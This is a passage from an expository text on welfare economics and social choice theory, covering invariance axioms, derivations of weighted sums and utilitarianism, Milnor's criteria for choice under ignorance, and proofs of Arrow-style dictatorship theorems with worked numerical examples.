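A common unit with separate origins suits an observer who can compare the strength of preferences but not how well off people are. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to keep a job more strongly than someone else prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. We can accept this comparison without knowing which of the two has the better life.

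Finding the common unit is harder. One proposal counts the smallest differences in desirability that each person can notice. D'Aspremont quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's objection that noticing more steps between two candidates doesn't show that a voter cares more. If a discerning voter ranks 100 candidates one by one, and a voter devoted to a single issue divides them into two camps, the first may see 99 steps between two candidates where the second sees only one.

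An observer can compare two people's utility levels by asking whether it would be better to be person 1 under x or person 2 under y. D'Aspremont points out that this turns a comparison between people into one observer's preference, which another observer may not share.

### Which axioms are stronger

An invariance axiom that permits more transformations is stronger, because the ranking has to stay the same under more changes. A stronger axiom therefore lets the functional use less information. Suppose there are two people and three alternatives, and all six utilities are different. If we can compare levels between people, the six numbers can be ordered in 720 ways, and the functional may treat each order differently. If we can only compare levels within each person's utilities, each person has 6 possible orders. That leaves 6 × 6 = 36 cases, so the functional has less freedom.

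The utility vectors (1, 6) and (3, 3) show how this affects particular orderings. The last column of the next table uses the higher utility plus three times the lower.

| Change | Vectors | Sum | Minimum | Higher + 3 × lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 6) and (3, 3) | first wins, 7 to 6 | second wins, 3 to 1 | second wins, 12 to 9 |
| Separate origins: add 10 for person 1 | (11, 6) and (13, 3) | first wins, 17 to 16 | first wins, 6 to 3 | first wins, 29 to 22 |
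| Common increasing: 6 becomes 4 | (1, 4) and (3, 3) | second wins, 6 to 5 | second wins, 3 to 1 | second wins, 12 to 7 |
| Common increasing: 6 becomes 100 | (1, 100) and (3, 3) | first wins, 101 to 6 | second wins, 3 to 1 | first wins, 103 to 12 |
| Common origin and unit: 10 + 2u | (12, 22) and (16, 16) | first wins, 34 to 32 | second wins, 16 to 12 | second wins, 64 to 58 |

The sum ordering is invariant to separate changes of origin, because these add the same amount to both totals. The minimum ordering is invariant to common increasing transformations, because the lowest entry in each vector stays the lowest. The mixed ordering is invariant to neither, but all three orderings are invariant to a common change of origin and unit. None of the three is invariant to separate increasing transformations, because these include every change in the table and each ordering is altered by at least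 one of those changes. A dictatorship by person 1 is invariant even to these, because they never change whether person 1 prefers the second vector.

With suitable further axioms, invariance to translations leads to weighted sums, invariance to separate increasing transformations of each person's utility leads to dictatorship, and invariance to a common increasing transformation leads to leximin or its opposite, which gives priority to the best-off.

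The main implications form four chains, in which each axiom implies the next:

- Separate increasing → separate origins and units → separate origins with a common unit → common origin and unit → common translation.
- Separate increasing → common increasing → common origin and unit → common rescaling.
- Separate origins with a common unit → separate translation → common translation.
- Separate origins and units → separate rescaling → common rescaling.

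Common translation and common rescaling are the weakest axioms here, and neither implies the other. Ordering by the sum of square roots satisfies common rescaling (multiplying every utility by 4, for example, doubles every total). It violates common translation, because it ranks (3, 3) above (1, 6), but adding 10 to every entry reverses the ranking, putting (11, 16) above (13, 13). The earlier ordering by the sum of −e⁻ᵘ satisfies common translation but violates common rescaling. It also ranks (3, 3) above (1, 6), but dividing every utility by 10 reverses the ranking.

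Sen observed in 1970 that, for a single ordering, invariance to separate changes of each person's origin and unit is equivalent to invariance to separate increasing transformations. This is because comparing two vectors involves only two numbers per person, and a change of origin and unit can match the effect of any increasing transformation on two numbers. For example, if an increasing transformation turns someone's utilities from 2 and 5 into 10 and 100, so does −50 + 30u. The ratios of a person's own gains, which changes of origin and unit preserve, therefore don't help to rank two alternatives unless the ranking can depend on a third. Relative utilitarianism allows this because it sets each person's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1 before adding, and so it violates binary independence.

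An axiom that permits a common change of origin with separate changes of unit is also equivalent to one that permits separate changes of both, because two changes of the first kind in succession can produce any combination of separate origins and units. D'Aspremont and Gevers report Avinash Dixit's observation that a change of the first kind cannot always be undone by another of the same kind. For example, if person 1's utilities change from u to 1 + u and person 2's from u to 1 + 2u, reversing the change means subtracting 1 from person 1's utilities, but halving person 2's and then subtracting ½.

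### Zero and negative utilities

Rescaling utilities leaves zero fixed, so even if each person's utility has its own unit, an observer can still tell that one person is above zero and another below it. The consequences of a rescaling axiom therefore depend on which utilities the domain includes.

If all utilities are positive, we can rank vectors by the product of their entries. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the ranking stays the same. It also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. If utilities can be negative, however, (−2, −3) would rank above (1, 1) because its product is 6.

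No other ordering can replace the product on the full space. Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, proves that separate rescaling, anonymity and strong Pareto are incompatible when utilities can have any sign. With two people, weak Pareto is enough for a contradiction:

1. By anonymity, (1, −1) ties with (−1, 1).
2. Doubling person 1's utility preserves the tie, so (2, −1) ties with (−2, 1).
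3. By anonymity, (−2, 1) ties with (1, −2), so (2, −1) ties with (1, −2).
4. But both people are better off in (2, −1), so weak Pareto ranks it strictly higher.

The sign of utilities also matters when everyone's utility is measured in the same unit. On positive utilities, the sum of square roots gives priority to the worse-off, is continuous and separable, and satisfies common rescaling. In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel notes that no ordering on the full space has all these properties if it also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto and favours every transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person that leaves the giver at least as well off as the receiver.

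D'Aspremont and Gevers therefore state the rescaling axioms for domains in which all utilities have the same sign. They also argue that ratios make little sense when the signs differ. A manager can compare two salespeople by the ratio of their sales, but it would be odd to divide one department's profit by another's loss. Anyone applying a theorem about ratio scales should check whether it covers all vectors or only positive ones.

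### Does measurement justify invariance?

The usual argument for invariance is that doubling every utility number may reflect only a halving of the unit, which should not affect the ranking. Sen pointed out in 1977 that the numbers can also double because everyone is really better off, yet the axiom still requires the same ranking.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, show how this can make binary independence conflict with invariance to a change of unit. Suppose utility is life expectancy. Under x, two people can expect 40 and 70 years, and under y they can expect 50 each. An observer adds the years if everyone reaches 25 under both alternatives, and otherwise prefers the alternative with the higher minimum. The observer therefore prefers x, with 110 years to 100. If all four life expectancies halve, x gives 20 and 35 years and y gives 25 each,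 so the observer prefers y. But if we express these shorter lives in half-years, the vectors are again (40, 70) and (50, 50). Binary independence then requires the observer to prefer x, while invariance to the change of unit requires the observer to prefer y.

Morreau and Weymark's solution is to record the scale along with the table. Pareto indifference and binary independence then apply only to tables on the same scale, and they yield a separate ordering for each scale. Invariance determines how these orderings are related, so the threshold of 25 years becomes 50 half-years. But it no longer restricts the ordering for years, which can be any ordering that satisfies the other axioms. This removes the conflict, but the invariance axiom loses most of its power to single out a rule. For example, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) derived the utilitarian sum from anonymity, strong Pareto, and invariance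 under separate origins with a common unit. When the scale is recorded, only anonymity and strong Pareto restrict the ordering on any one scale, and many orderings satisfy both.

In *Ethics without numbers*, Nebel ranks lists of amounts of well-being rather than lists of numbers. Doubling an amount is then always a real change. One of his examples ranks lists by the sum of −e⁻ʳ, where r is the ratio of each person's well-being to a fixed amount λ. This uses only ratios, but halving everyone's well-being can reverse the ranking of two lists, so it violates common rescaling. Nebel compares λ to a half-life in a law of decay, which is a definite length of time even though time has no natural unit. On this analogy, λ need not be a natural unit of well-being.

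The same strategy works when we can only compare levels. A rule might rank outcomes by how many people are above some fixed level of well-being, and break ties by leximin. This rule violates invariance under common increasing transformations, but it needs only comparisons of levels. Nebel gives the analogy of a collector who wants only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale, which orders minerals without measuring the gaps between them. A similar rule with a separate fixed level for each person avoids dictatorship without comparing people's well-being.

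The formulas also depend on how we choose to represent equal gains. We usually use equal differences, but we could use equal ratios by replacing each utility u with 10ᵘ. The utilities 1, 2 and 3 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and adding 1 on the old scale means multiplying by 10 on the new one. Ordering by sums becomes ordering by products, although the ethical view is the same. We therefore cannot tell which transformations are harmless until we know what differences and ratios between the numbers represent.

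Someone who still wants invariance needs a further principle. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce 1986) defines types of scale by the symmetries of the underlying structure, which are the transformations that preserve all its relations. Nebel considers the principle that rankings must respect these symmetries. One argument for it is that we judge how well off people are only by comparison, so we could never tell which of two assignments related by a symmetry was correct. He replies that the correct ranking may not always be knowable, and that we might judge some alternatives better than others before knowing everyone's exact well-being. But he accepts that a theory without special levels or amounts is simpler, other things being equal.

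The theorems that use invariance axioms still hold despite these objections, but their interpretation changes. The axioms amount to an ethical claim that no particular level or amount of well-being matters in itself. That is plausible for an arbitrary amount like λ, but less so for the level below which a life is not worth living. D'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that our ethical intuitions give little direct help with these axioms, and propose judging them by the rankings they produce when combined with other axioms.

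### Starting without utilities

Another approach is to derive utilities within the theory. *Extensive measurement in social choice*, by Nebel, starts from each person's ranking of alternatives and an operation that combines alternatives, such as letting one period of history follow another. This is modelled on measuring length by laying rods end to end. If the rankings satisfy certain axioms, we can assign utilities so that the utility of a combination is the sum of the utilities of its parts. For instance, if three copies of x are as good for someone as two copies of y, then x has two-thirds of y's utility. These comparisons fix the ratios between a person's utilities but not the unit.

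Nebel then lets the ranking of x and y depend on how people rank these alternatives and their combinations. Together with Pareto indifference, this gives a single ordering of utility vectors, and invariance under separate rescaling follows without a further axiom. Two tables that differ only in people's units represent the same individual rankings, so the functional must treat them the same. This answers the complaint that invariance is an extra assumption, but only because the framework takes rankings as its input. Someone who thinks that absolute amounts of well-being matter would reject that input.

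In *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, Marchant starts from people's preferences over lotteries and characterises rules that choose the alternatives with the highest sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. His axioms refer only to preferences, which he considers easier to observe and interpret than utilities. The distinctive axiom specifies how many people with weak preferences balance one person with a strong preference. Suppose ten people rank x first, y second and z last, and are indifferent between getting y for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of x and a 10% chance of z. Their preference for x over y is then a tenth as strong as their preference for x over z. An eleventh person has the same pattern of preferences, but with y first, z second and x last. The axiom requires the rule to choose both x and y or neither, because the ten weak preferences for x balance the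 one strong preference for y.

This removes the ambiguity between real changes and changes of scale, but people's utilities still have to be compared. The axiom assumes that the gap between first and last place is equally important for people whose preferences have the same pattern. Marchant doesn't claim that this is compelling and says he chose his axioms for transparency. The theorem doesn't fix the relative size of the units for people whose preferences have different patterns, so relative utilitarianism, which gives everyone the same range from 0 to 1, is only one of the rules it allows.

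## Deriving weighted sums from translation invariance

Translation invariance makes the trade-off between one person's gain and another's loss the same wherever the two people start. Suppose an observer ranks (3, −1) as equal to (0, 0), so that a gain of 3 for person 1 makes up for a loss of 1 to person 2. If we add 10 to person 1's utility and 50 to person 2's in both vectors, we get (13, 49) and (10, 50), which must also tie. The trade-off therefore can't depend on which of them is worse off.

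A weighted sum with weights 1 and 3 has this property. The central theorem about translation invariance is that, given two mild further axioms, only weighted sums have it:

An ordering of all vectors in n-dimensional space satisfies weak Pareto, translation invariance and continuity if and only if there are non-negative weights λ₁, …, λₙ, not all zero, such that u is at least as good as v exactly when

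λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ ≥ λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ.

Only the ratios of the weights matter, since weights of 2 and 6 give the same ordering as 1 and 3. It is easy to show that weighted sums satisfy the theorem's conditions. Adding the same vector to u and v adds the same amount to both weighted sums, so their ranking doesn't change. Raising everyone's utility raises the weighted sum, because at least one weight is positive, and small changes in utilities make only small changes in the sum.

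### The proof

The harder half is deriving the weights from the axioms. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapt their proof from *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions*, a 1954 textbook by the statisticians David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick. The version here is shorter because it uses continuity from the start. In what follows, λ·u is the weighted sum of u, and 0 is the origin, the vector in which everyone has zero.

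1. **Compare everything with the origin.** Subtracting v from both u and v turns them into u − v and 0. By translation invariance, u is at least as good as v exactly when u − v is at least as good as 0. So the whole ordering is contained in one set, S, the vectors at least as good as the origin.

2. **Sums stay in S.** Let s and s′ be in S. Adding s′ to both s and 0 shows that s + s′ is at least as good as s′, which is at least as good as 0. By transitivity, s + s′ is in S.

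3. **Positive multiples stay in S.** Let s be in S and m a positive whole number. Then ms is in S by step 2. So is s/m. If it were not, 0 would rank strictly above s/m. Adding s/m to both, we would find s/m strictly above 2s/m, then 2s/m strictly above 3s/m, and eventually 0 strictly above s, a contradiction. So S contains every positive rational multiple of s. Every positive real number is a limit of rational ones, and continuity makes S closed, so S contains the real multiples too.

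4. **S is convex.** A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A point on the segment between s and s′ has the form ts + (1 − t)s′, with t between 0 and 1. Both terms are in S by step 3, and their sum is in S by step 2.

5. **A hyperplane supplies the weights.** The origin is in S. For any positive ε, however small, weak Pareto ranks (−ε, …, −ε) below the origin, so that vector is outside S. The origin is therefore on the boundary of S, and some hyperplane touches S there and has all of S on one side. In symbols, there are weights λ, not all zero, such that λ·s ≥ 0 for every s in S.

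6. **No weight is negative.** By weak Pareto, every vector whose entries are all positive is in S. If λ₁ were negative, the vector (M, 1, …, 1) would have a negative weighted sum for large enough M, which contradicts step 5. The same goes for the other weights.

7. **A higher weighted sum ranks strictly higher.** If λ·u < λ·v, then u − v has a negative weighted sum. By step 5 it is not in S, so v ranks strictly above u.

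8. **Equal weighted sums tie.** Suppose λ·u = λ·v, and let w = u − v, so that λ·w = 0. Adding a small ε to every entry of w makes its weighted sum positive, so by step 7 the new vector ranks above the origin and is in S. As ε shrinks to zero these vectors converge to w. Since S is closed, w is in S, and u is at least as good as v. Exchanging u and v gives the reverse, so they tie.

For two people with weights 1 and 3, S is the half-plane on and above the line u₁ + 3u₂ = 0.

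The theorem does not determine the weights, and a dictatorship is the special case in which all but one are zero. Replacing weak Pareto with strong Pareto makes every weight positive, because if someone had zero weight, a gain to that person alone would leave a tie, which strong Pareto rules out. Anonymity makes the weights equal. With two people, (2, 7) must tie with (7, 2), so 2λ₁ + 7λ₂ = 7λ₁ + 2λ₂, which holds only if λ₁ = λ₂. If utilities cannot be compared between people at all, only one person can have a nonzero weight, and showing this is one way to prove Arrow's impossibility theorem.

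The proof also requires the whole space, since it subtracts vectors and scales them without limit. In mechanism design, people's possible reports may lie within a limited range, so the theorem has to hold on open convex sets of vectors.

### Removing translation invariance

Ranking by the minimum satisfies weak Pareto and continuity, and S is then the set of vectors with no negative entry. That set is convex, so steps 2 to 6 hold, but step 1 fails. The minimum ranks (3, 3) above (1, 6) but ranks their difference, (2, −3), below the origin, so S doesn't determine the ordering. Ranking by the maximum fails at step 2 as well as step 1, because (1, −2) and (−2, 1) are both at least as good as (0, 0) but their sum, (−1, −1), is worse.

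Sums of transformed utilities, such as the sum of cubes, also satisfy the other two axioms. The ranking by the sum of cubes is unchanged when we add a constant a, which may differ between people, to each person's u³ instead of to u. This replaces u with the cube root of a + u³. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, prove a general result for rankings by the sum of g(u), where g is continuous and increasing. The only continuous increasing changes to utilities that never affect such a ranking are those that multiply everyone's g(u) by the same positive number and add a constant that may differ between people. They find it difficult to justify treating exactly these changes as harmless unless g is a straight line, and they count this as an important advantage of utilitarianism over the other rankings of this form.

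This advantage depends on the choice of scale, as in the earlier example of 10ᵘ. Anyone who regards equal steps in u³ as equal gains can enter u³ in the table, and the theorem then gives a weighted sum of the u³ values.

### Removing continuity

Without continuity, the steps up to 7 still hold with a small change, but step 8 fails. The standard example is the lexicographic ordering of pairs, which compares person 1's utility first and uses person 2's only to break ties. It satisfies translation invariance and even strong Pareto, but it violates continuity because (1, 0), (½, 0), (⅓, 0) and so on all rank above (0, 1), while their limit, (0, 0), ranks below it.

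With weights 1 and 0, a vector with a higher weighted sum ranks strictly higher. But (1, 5) and (1, 2) have equal weighted sums, and the ordering ranks (1, 5) higher. Giving person 2 a small positive weight doesn't solve the problem, because the ordering ranks (1, −M) above (0, 0) for every M. For any positive weight on person 2, (1, −M) has the lower weighted sum when M is large enough.

No function at all can represent the lexicographic ordering by giving better pairs higher numbers. For each utility x of person 1, such a function would give (x, 1) a higher number than (x, 0), and there would be a rational number between the two. The intervals for different values of x don't overlap, so each x would have its own rational number. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

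Step 3 used continuity to get from rational multiples to real ones. To repair it, D'Aspremont and Gevers work with a slightly smaller set, Q, of all vectors that exceed some member of S in every entry. In the lexicographic example, S is the open right half-plane plus the upper half of the vertical axis (including the origin), and Q is the open right half-plane alone. If q exceeds a member s of S in every entry and μ is a positive real number, then μq exceeds κs in every entry for any rational κ close enough to μ. This puts μq in Q, so Q is convex and the hyperplane exists. Their proof also needs only a weaker form of translation invariance, in which adding the same vector to both sides may turn a strict ranking into a tie but must never reverse it.

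We can still choose how to rank vectors with equal sums. For example, we could favour whichever is better for person 1. Blackorby and Bossert call an ordering weakly utilitarian if a vector with a higher sum always ranks strictly higher, however the ordering ranks vectors with equal sums.

An axiom that guarantees some ties can replace continuity. Suppose that for any two people there is at least one tie in which one gains, the other loses and nobody else is affected. d'Aspremont and Gevers show that if the ranking is also invariant to a common change of unit, it must order vectors by a weighted sum with positive weights. To see why with two people, suppose that (3, −1) ties with the origin. Then so does (3b, −b) for every positive b, and translation invariance extends these ties to every pair of vectors with equal weighted sums.

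The change of unit is necessary because translation invariance alone covers only rational values of b, which leaves room for strange orderings. There are functions f with f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, f(1) = 0 and f(√2) = 1, although their existence depends on the axiom of choice and they have no explicit formula. If we rank two-person vectors by their sum and break ties by f of person 1's utility, then (1, 0) ties with (0, 1), but (√2, 0) ranks above (0, √2).

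### Removing weak Pareto

Weak Pareto ensures that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Without it, translation invariance and continuity would allow an ordering that ranks vectors by person 1's utility minus person 2's, which puts (5, 0) above (6, 6) even though both people are better off in (6, 6). They would also allow the ordering that ties all vectors, in which every weight is zero.

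These are the only new kinds of case. Steps 1 to 4 don't use weak Pareto, so S is still closed, convex and closed under positive multiples. By completeness, w or −w is in S for every vector w. S must therefore be a half-space or the whole space. A half-space corresponds to a weighted sum with weights of any sign, and the whole space to universal indifference. Adding anonymity leaves only the sum, its reverse and universal indifference.

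Blackwell and Girshick used a different dominance condition, under which one vector is at least as good as another if it is at least as high in every entry. This condition rules out negative weights but allows indifference between all vectors, whereas weak Pareto rules out both.

### Milnor's proof for the unweighted sum

If we assume anonymity, we don't need continuity or hyperplanes. Milnor's proof derives the unweighted sum from weak Pareto, anonymity and translation invariance alone. D'Aspremont and Gevers brought this proof into social choice, using slightly stronger axioms than it needs.

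The main task is to show that two vectors with the same sum tie. Take (7, 1, 4) and (3, 6, 3), which both add up to 12. We sort each vector from lowest to highest, subtract the smaller of the two entries in each position from both, and repeat:

| Step | First vector | Second vector |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (7, 1, 4) | (3, 6, 3) |
| Sort | (1, 4, 7) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Subtract (1, 3, 6) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0) |
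| Sort | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Sort | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Subtract (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

By anonymity, each vector ties with its sorted version. By translation invariance, subtracting the same vector from both sides preserves the ranking. The original vectors therefore rank against each other as (0, 0, 0) ranks against itself, so they tie.

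The procedure ends within n rounds for n people. After the first subtraction, no entry is negative and each position has a zero in at least one of the two vectors, so there are at least n zeros. Later rounds keep these zeros. As long as the vectors are not all zeros, each has a positive entry, because their sums are equal. Sorting puts the largest entry of each vector in the last position, and subtracting the smaller of the two from both creates a new zero. When each vector has only one positive entry left, the two entries are equal, so the next subtraction turns both into zeros.

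Now suppose the sums differ, as with (8, 2, 5), which sums to 15, and (3, 6, 3), which sums to 12. Subtracting 1 from each entry of the first vector removes the difference of 3 and gives (7, 1, 4), which ties with (3, 6, 3), as we have just seen. By weak Pareto, (8, 2, 5) ranks above (7, 1, 4), so it also ranks above (3, 6, 3).

The proof conflicts with giving priority to the worst-off at the first subtraction. Ranking by the minimum places (3, 3, 6) above (1, 4, 7), but the subtraction turns these vectors into (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which tie. The first person in (3, 3, 6) goes from being one of the two worst-off to being the best-off because the proof subtracts a different amount from each person's utility. A common translation, which subtracts the same amount from everyone, would have preserved everyone's rank, but Milnor's argument could not have used it.

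### Dropping transitivity

Milnor's steps compare two vectors at a time, which makes it possible to assume less about the ranking. Denicolò's (1999) *A characterization of utilitarianism without the transitivity axiom* drops transitivity and slightly strengthens anonymity. The stronger condition, as d'Aspremont and Gevers state it, is that if u is at least as good as some vector t, then so is every permutation of u. Ordinary anonymity requires only that u tie with its permutations. The two conditions are equivalent when one vector is a permutation of the other and the ranking is transitive, but they can differ without transitivity.

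The stronger condition matters because a relation can satisfy weak Pareto, ordinary anonymity and translation invariance without being transitive. An example is the relation that ranks one vector strictly above another if everyone is better off in the first, and otherwise treats the two as tied. Then (2, 2) ties with (3, 0) and (3, 0) ties with (1, 1), but (2, 2) beats (1, 1). The stronger condition excludes this relation because (0, 3) ties with (4, 1), while (3, 0), a permutation of (0, 3), loses to (4, 1).

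With the stronger condition, we can sort either vector without changing how the two compare. The condition says this directly for the vector on the left. It also covers the vector on the right, because translation invariance turns "t is at least as good as u" into "−u is at least as good as −t", which puts u on the left. The proof for equal sums then runs as before. For unequal sums, the earlier proof used transitivity to go through (7, 1, 4), but we can apply the table's steps directly to (8, 2, 5) and (3, 6, 3). Every entry of the first vector stays 1 higher than in the table, up to the order of the entries, so the procedure ends with (1, 1, 1) against (0, 0, 0), and weak Pareto implies that the first vector is better. The ranking is therefore transitive, even though we no longer assume it.

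### Dropping invariance

Blackorby and colleagues also derive the unweighted sum from just weak Pareto and incremental equity, an axiom that does not concern utility scales. Incremental equity requires that changing one person's utility by a given amount be equally good whoever that person is. For example, adding 1 to the utility of someone at 100 is as good as adding 1 to the utility of someone at 0.

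It follows that moving utility from one person to another never changes a vector's rank. We can therefore use such transfers to give everyone the same utility. Starting from (7, 1, 4), moving 3 from person 1 to person 3 gives (4, 1, 7), and then moving 3 from person 3 to person 2 gives (4, 4, 4). Starting from (3, 6, 3), moving 1 from person 3 to person 1 gives (4, 6, 2), and then moving 2 from person 2 to person 3 also gives (4, 4, 4), so the two starting vectors tie. In general, every vector ties with the vector that gives everyone its average utility, and weak Pareto ranks these constant vectors by that average.

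The proof is short because the axiom is already close to the conclusion. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that many people will see it as a requirement of equity, since it applies regardless of who is better off and how large the transfer is. Its advantage is that this disregard for distribution is easy to see. Translation invariance and anonymity together also exclude any concern for distribution, but a reader could accept the first as a point about measurement and the second as a point about impartiality without noticing this.

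### Choices under ignorance

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies criteria for a single person who must choose an act without knowing which state of the world will occur or how probable each state is. The version that social choice theorists usually cite appeared in 1954. Blackwell and Girshick also studied such decisions. Each vector lists the payoffs of one act, with one entry for each state, rather than the utilities of different people in a society. The mathematics is the same, and some authors leave the interpretation open. For example, Lahiri's *Three Welfare Orderings That are Fully Comparable Revisited* (2017) lets the entries belong to people, criteria or states of nature.

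On this reading, the weights act as probabilities once we rescale them to add up to 1, and the weighted sum is the expected payoff. A person whose ranking of acts satisfies weak Pareto, translation invariance and continuity therefore chooses as if they had assigned a probability to each state. Anonymity, which now means that the labels of the states don't matter, makes the probabilities equal. This is Laplace's rule of treating states as equally likely when we know nothing about them.

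Milnor compared Laplace's rule with three alternatives. Maximin, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, picks the act whose worst payoff is highest. Hurwicz's criterion ranks acts by a weighted average of their best and worst payoffs, with a fixed weight for optimism. Leonard Savage's minimax regret measures how far each act falls short of the best available act in each state, and picks the act whose largest shortfall is smallest.

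Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which earns 6 in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or barley, which earns 2 and 3. Laplace's rule favours wheat, with an average of 3 against 2.5. Maximin favours barley, with a minimum of 2 against 0. Minimax regret favours wheat, whose largest shortfall is 3 (in a dry year), while barley's is 4 (in a wet one). Three changes to the problem reveal where the criteria differ:

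- The government promises 10 in dry years, whatever the crop. The payoffs become (6, 10) and (2, 13), and maximin switches to wheat.
- The farmer divides dry years into hot and mild ones, with the same earnings in both. The payoffs become (6, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 3), and Laplace's rule switches to barley.
- Sorghum becomes available, earning 0 in a wet year and 8 in a dry one. The largest shortfall is now 8 for wheat and 5 for barley, so minimax regret ranks barley above wheat.

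| Criterion | Unaffected by a payment in one state | Unaffected by splitting a state | Unaffected by a new act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | yes | no | yes |
| Maximin | no | yes | yes |
| Hurwicz | no | yes | yes |
| Minimax regret | yes | yes | no |

The first column is translation invariance, and the last is the counterpart of binary independence. Minimax regret violates the property in the last column, so no single ordering of payoff vectors can reproduce its rankings.

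Milnor characterised all four criteria by selecting from one list of axioms. Each criterion gives a complete and transitive ranking, ignores the labels of acts and states, and ranks an act higher if it has a higher payoff in every state. Adding translation invariance and independence of new acts gives Laplace's rule. For maximin, Milnor replaced translation invariance with continuity, indifference to splitting states, and a convexity axiom, which requires that the average of two equally good acts be at least as good as either. Replacing convexity with invariance to a common origin and unit gives Hurwicz's criterion. With weight α on the best payoff, for instance, (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) both score 6α, but their average, (3, 3, 0), scores only 3α. The axioms for minimax regret include convexity and translation invariance, and allow new acts to affect the ranking only if they set a new best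 payoff in some state.

Hurwicz had characterised his own criterion before Milnor's paper appeared. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he credited his axioms to a discussion paper by Herman Chernoff.

These results also depend on which vectors are possible. Puppe and Schlag (2006) let the range of possible payoffs differ between states. Milnor's axioms still imply maximin if the ranges overlap. But if some states always give lower payoffs than all the others, the axioms also allow a person to ignore those bad states. This addresses a common complaint that maximin makes decisions depend on the worst state, however hopeless it is.

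Translation invariance is less plausible when the theorem is applied to people instead of states. Only one state will occur, so the farmer gets the extra 10 with either crop if the year is dry and with neither if it is wet, and the payment gives no obvious reason to switch. With people, everyone's utility is realised. Raising person 1's utility by 10 under both alternatives may mean that person 1 is no longer the worst-off, which gives anyone who cares about distribution a reason to rank the alternatives differently. Anonymity is more plausible for people, because the number of people is given, whereas Laplace's rule depends on how finely the farmer divides up the weather, and there is no correct number of states.

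## Proving impossibilities when utilities cannot be compared

Ranking by a weighted sum requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Arrow's procedures cannot make such comparisons, because their rankings must stay the same under any separate increasing transformation of each person's utilities. These transformations include adding a different constant to each person's utilities, so translation invariance holds and the weighted-sum theorem applies. They also include multiplying one person's utilities by 10, and very few weighted sums give the same ranking after that change.

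### From weights to a dictator

Suppose we rank vectors by adding two people's utilities with equal weights. Then (3, 0) ranks above (0, 1), since its sum is 3 rather than 1. If we multiply person 2's utilities by 10, the vectors become (3, 0) and (0, 10), and the second ranks higher, with a sum of 10 rather than 3. Each person still prefers the same vector as before, so the ranking should not have changed.

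Any two positive weights lead to the same problem. With weights λ₁ and λ₂, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, b) have weighted sums of λ₁ and λ₂b. The first vector ranks higher if b is small enough, and the second if b is large enough. But multiplying person 2's utilities by a positive number can turn any positive b into any other, so the ranking would have to be the same for every positive b. With more people, we give everyone else 0 in both vectors. At most one weight can therefore be positive, and by the weighted-sum theorem at least one is, so the ordering ranks vectors by one person's utility alone.

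This leads to a version of Arrow's theorem. Suppose that there are at least three alternatives and that a functional defined for every table satisfies binary independence, weak Pareto and invariance under separate increasing transformations. Then some person is a dictator, which means that whenever this person prefers x to y, x ranks strictly above y.

D'Aspremont and Gevers prove this result by reducing the functional to an ordering with the weak welfarism theorem, which does not need Pareto indifference. The ordering is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto. Showing that it is also invariant takes an extra step, because the functional may strictly rank alternatives that the ordering ties. If we rescale all vectors before comparing them, we get an ordering that is also continuous, satisfies weak Pareto and is compatible with the functional. Only one such ordering exists, so rescaling leaves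 the original ordering unchanged. The weights then identify the dictator. When the dictator is indifferent, the functional's ranking can still depend on other people's utilities or on facts other than utility.

The proof uses only changes of origin and unit, so it also covers utilities derived from choices between lotteries. Sen proved this extension of Arrow's result in 1970.

### A proof with four quadrants

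Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1984), in *Social Choice with Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, introduced a proof for two people that can be drawn on a plane and needs no hyperplane. It assumes Pareto indifference, so a single ordering reproduces the functional's rankings, including ties. The proof plots person 1's utility on the horizontal axis and person 2's on the vertical axis, and compares every vector with the origin.

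1. **Weak Pareto settles two quadrants.** Vectors in the upper right beat the origin, and vectors in the lower left lose to it.

2. **All vectors in the upper left compare with the origin in the same way.** For example, tripling person 1's utilities and halving person 2's turns (−1, 2) into (−3, 1) and leaves the origin in place. If one of these vectors beats the origin, so does the other. Suitable multipliers connect any two vectors in the quadrant, and the same holds in the lower right.

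3. **None of them ties with the origin.** If one did, they all would, so (−1, 2) and (−2, 1) would tie with each other. But both people are better off in (−1, 2).

4. **The upper left and lower right have opposite rankings.** Suppose (−1, 2) beats (0, 0). Adding 1 to person 1's utilities and subtracting 2 from person 2's turns these vectors into (0, 0) and (1, −2). The origin therefore beats (1, −2) and everything else in the lower right. If (−1, 2) loses to the origin, the same change shows that the lower right wins.

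5. **The line between two winning quadrants also wins.** If the upper left wins, then (0, 3) beats the origin, because it beats (−1, 2) by weak Pareto. Similarly, the line between two losing quadrants loses.

If the upper left ranks above the origin, so does everything above the horizontal axis, and everything below the axis ranks below the origin, so person 2 is the dictator. If the lower right ranks above the origin, the dictator is person 1. Subtracting one vector from both turns any comparison between two vectors into a comparison with the origin, so the same person dictates everywhere.

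Step 3 excludes exact trade-offs, because an observer who even once treats one person's gain as exactly making up for another's loss contradicts the other axioms.

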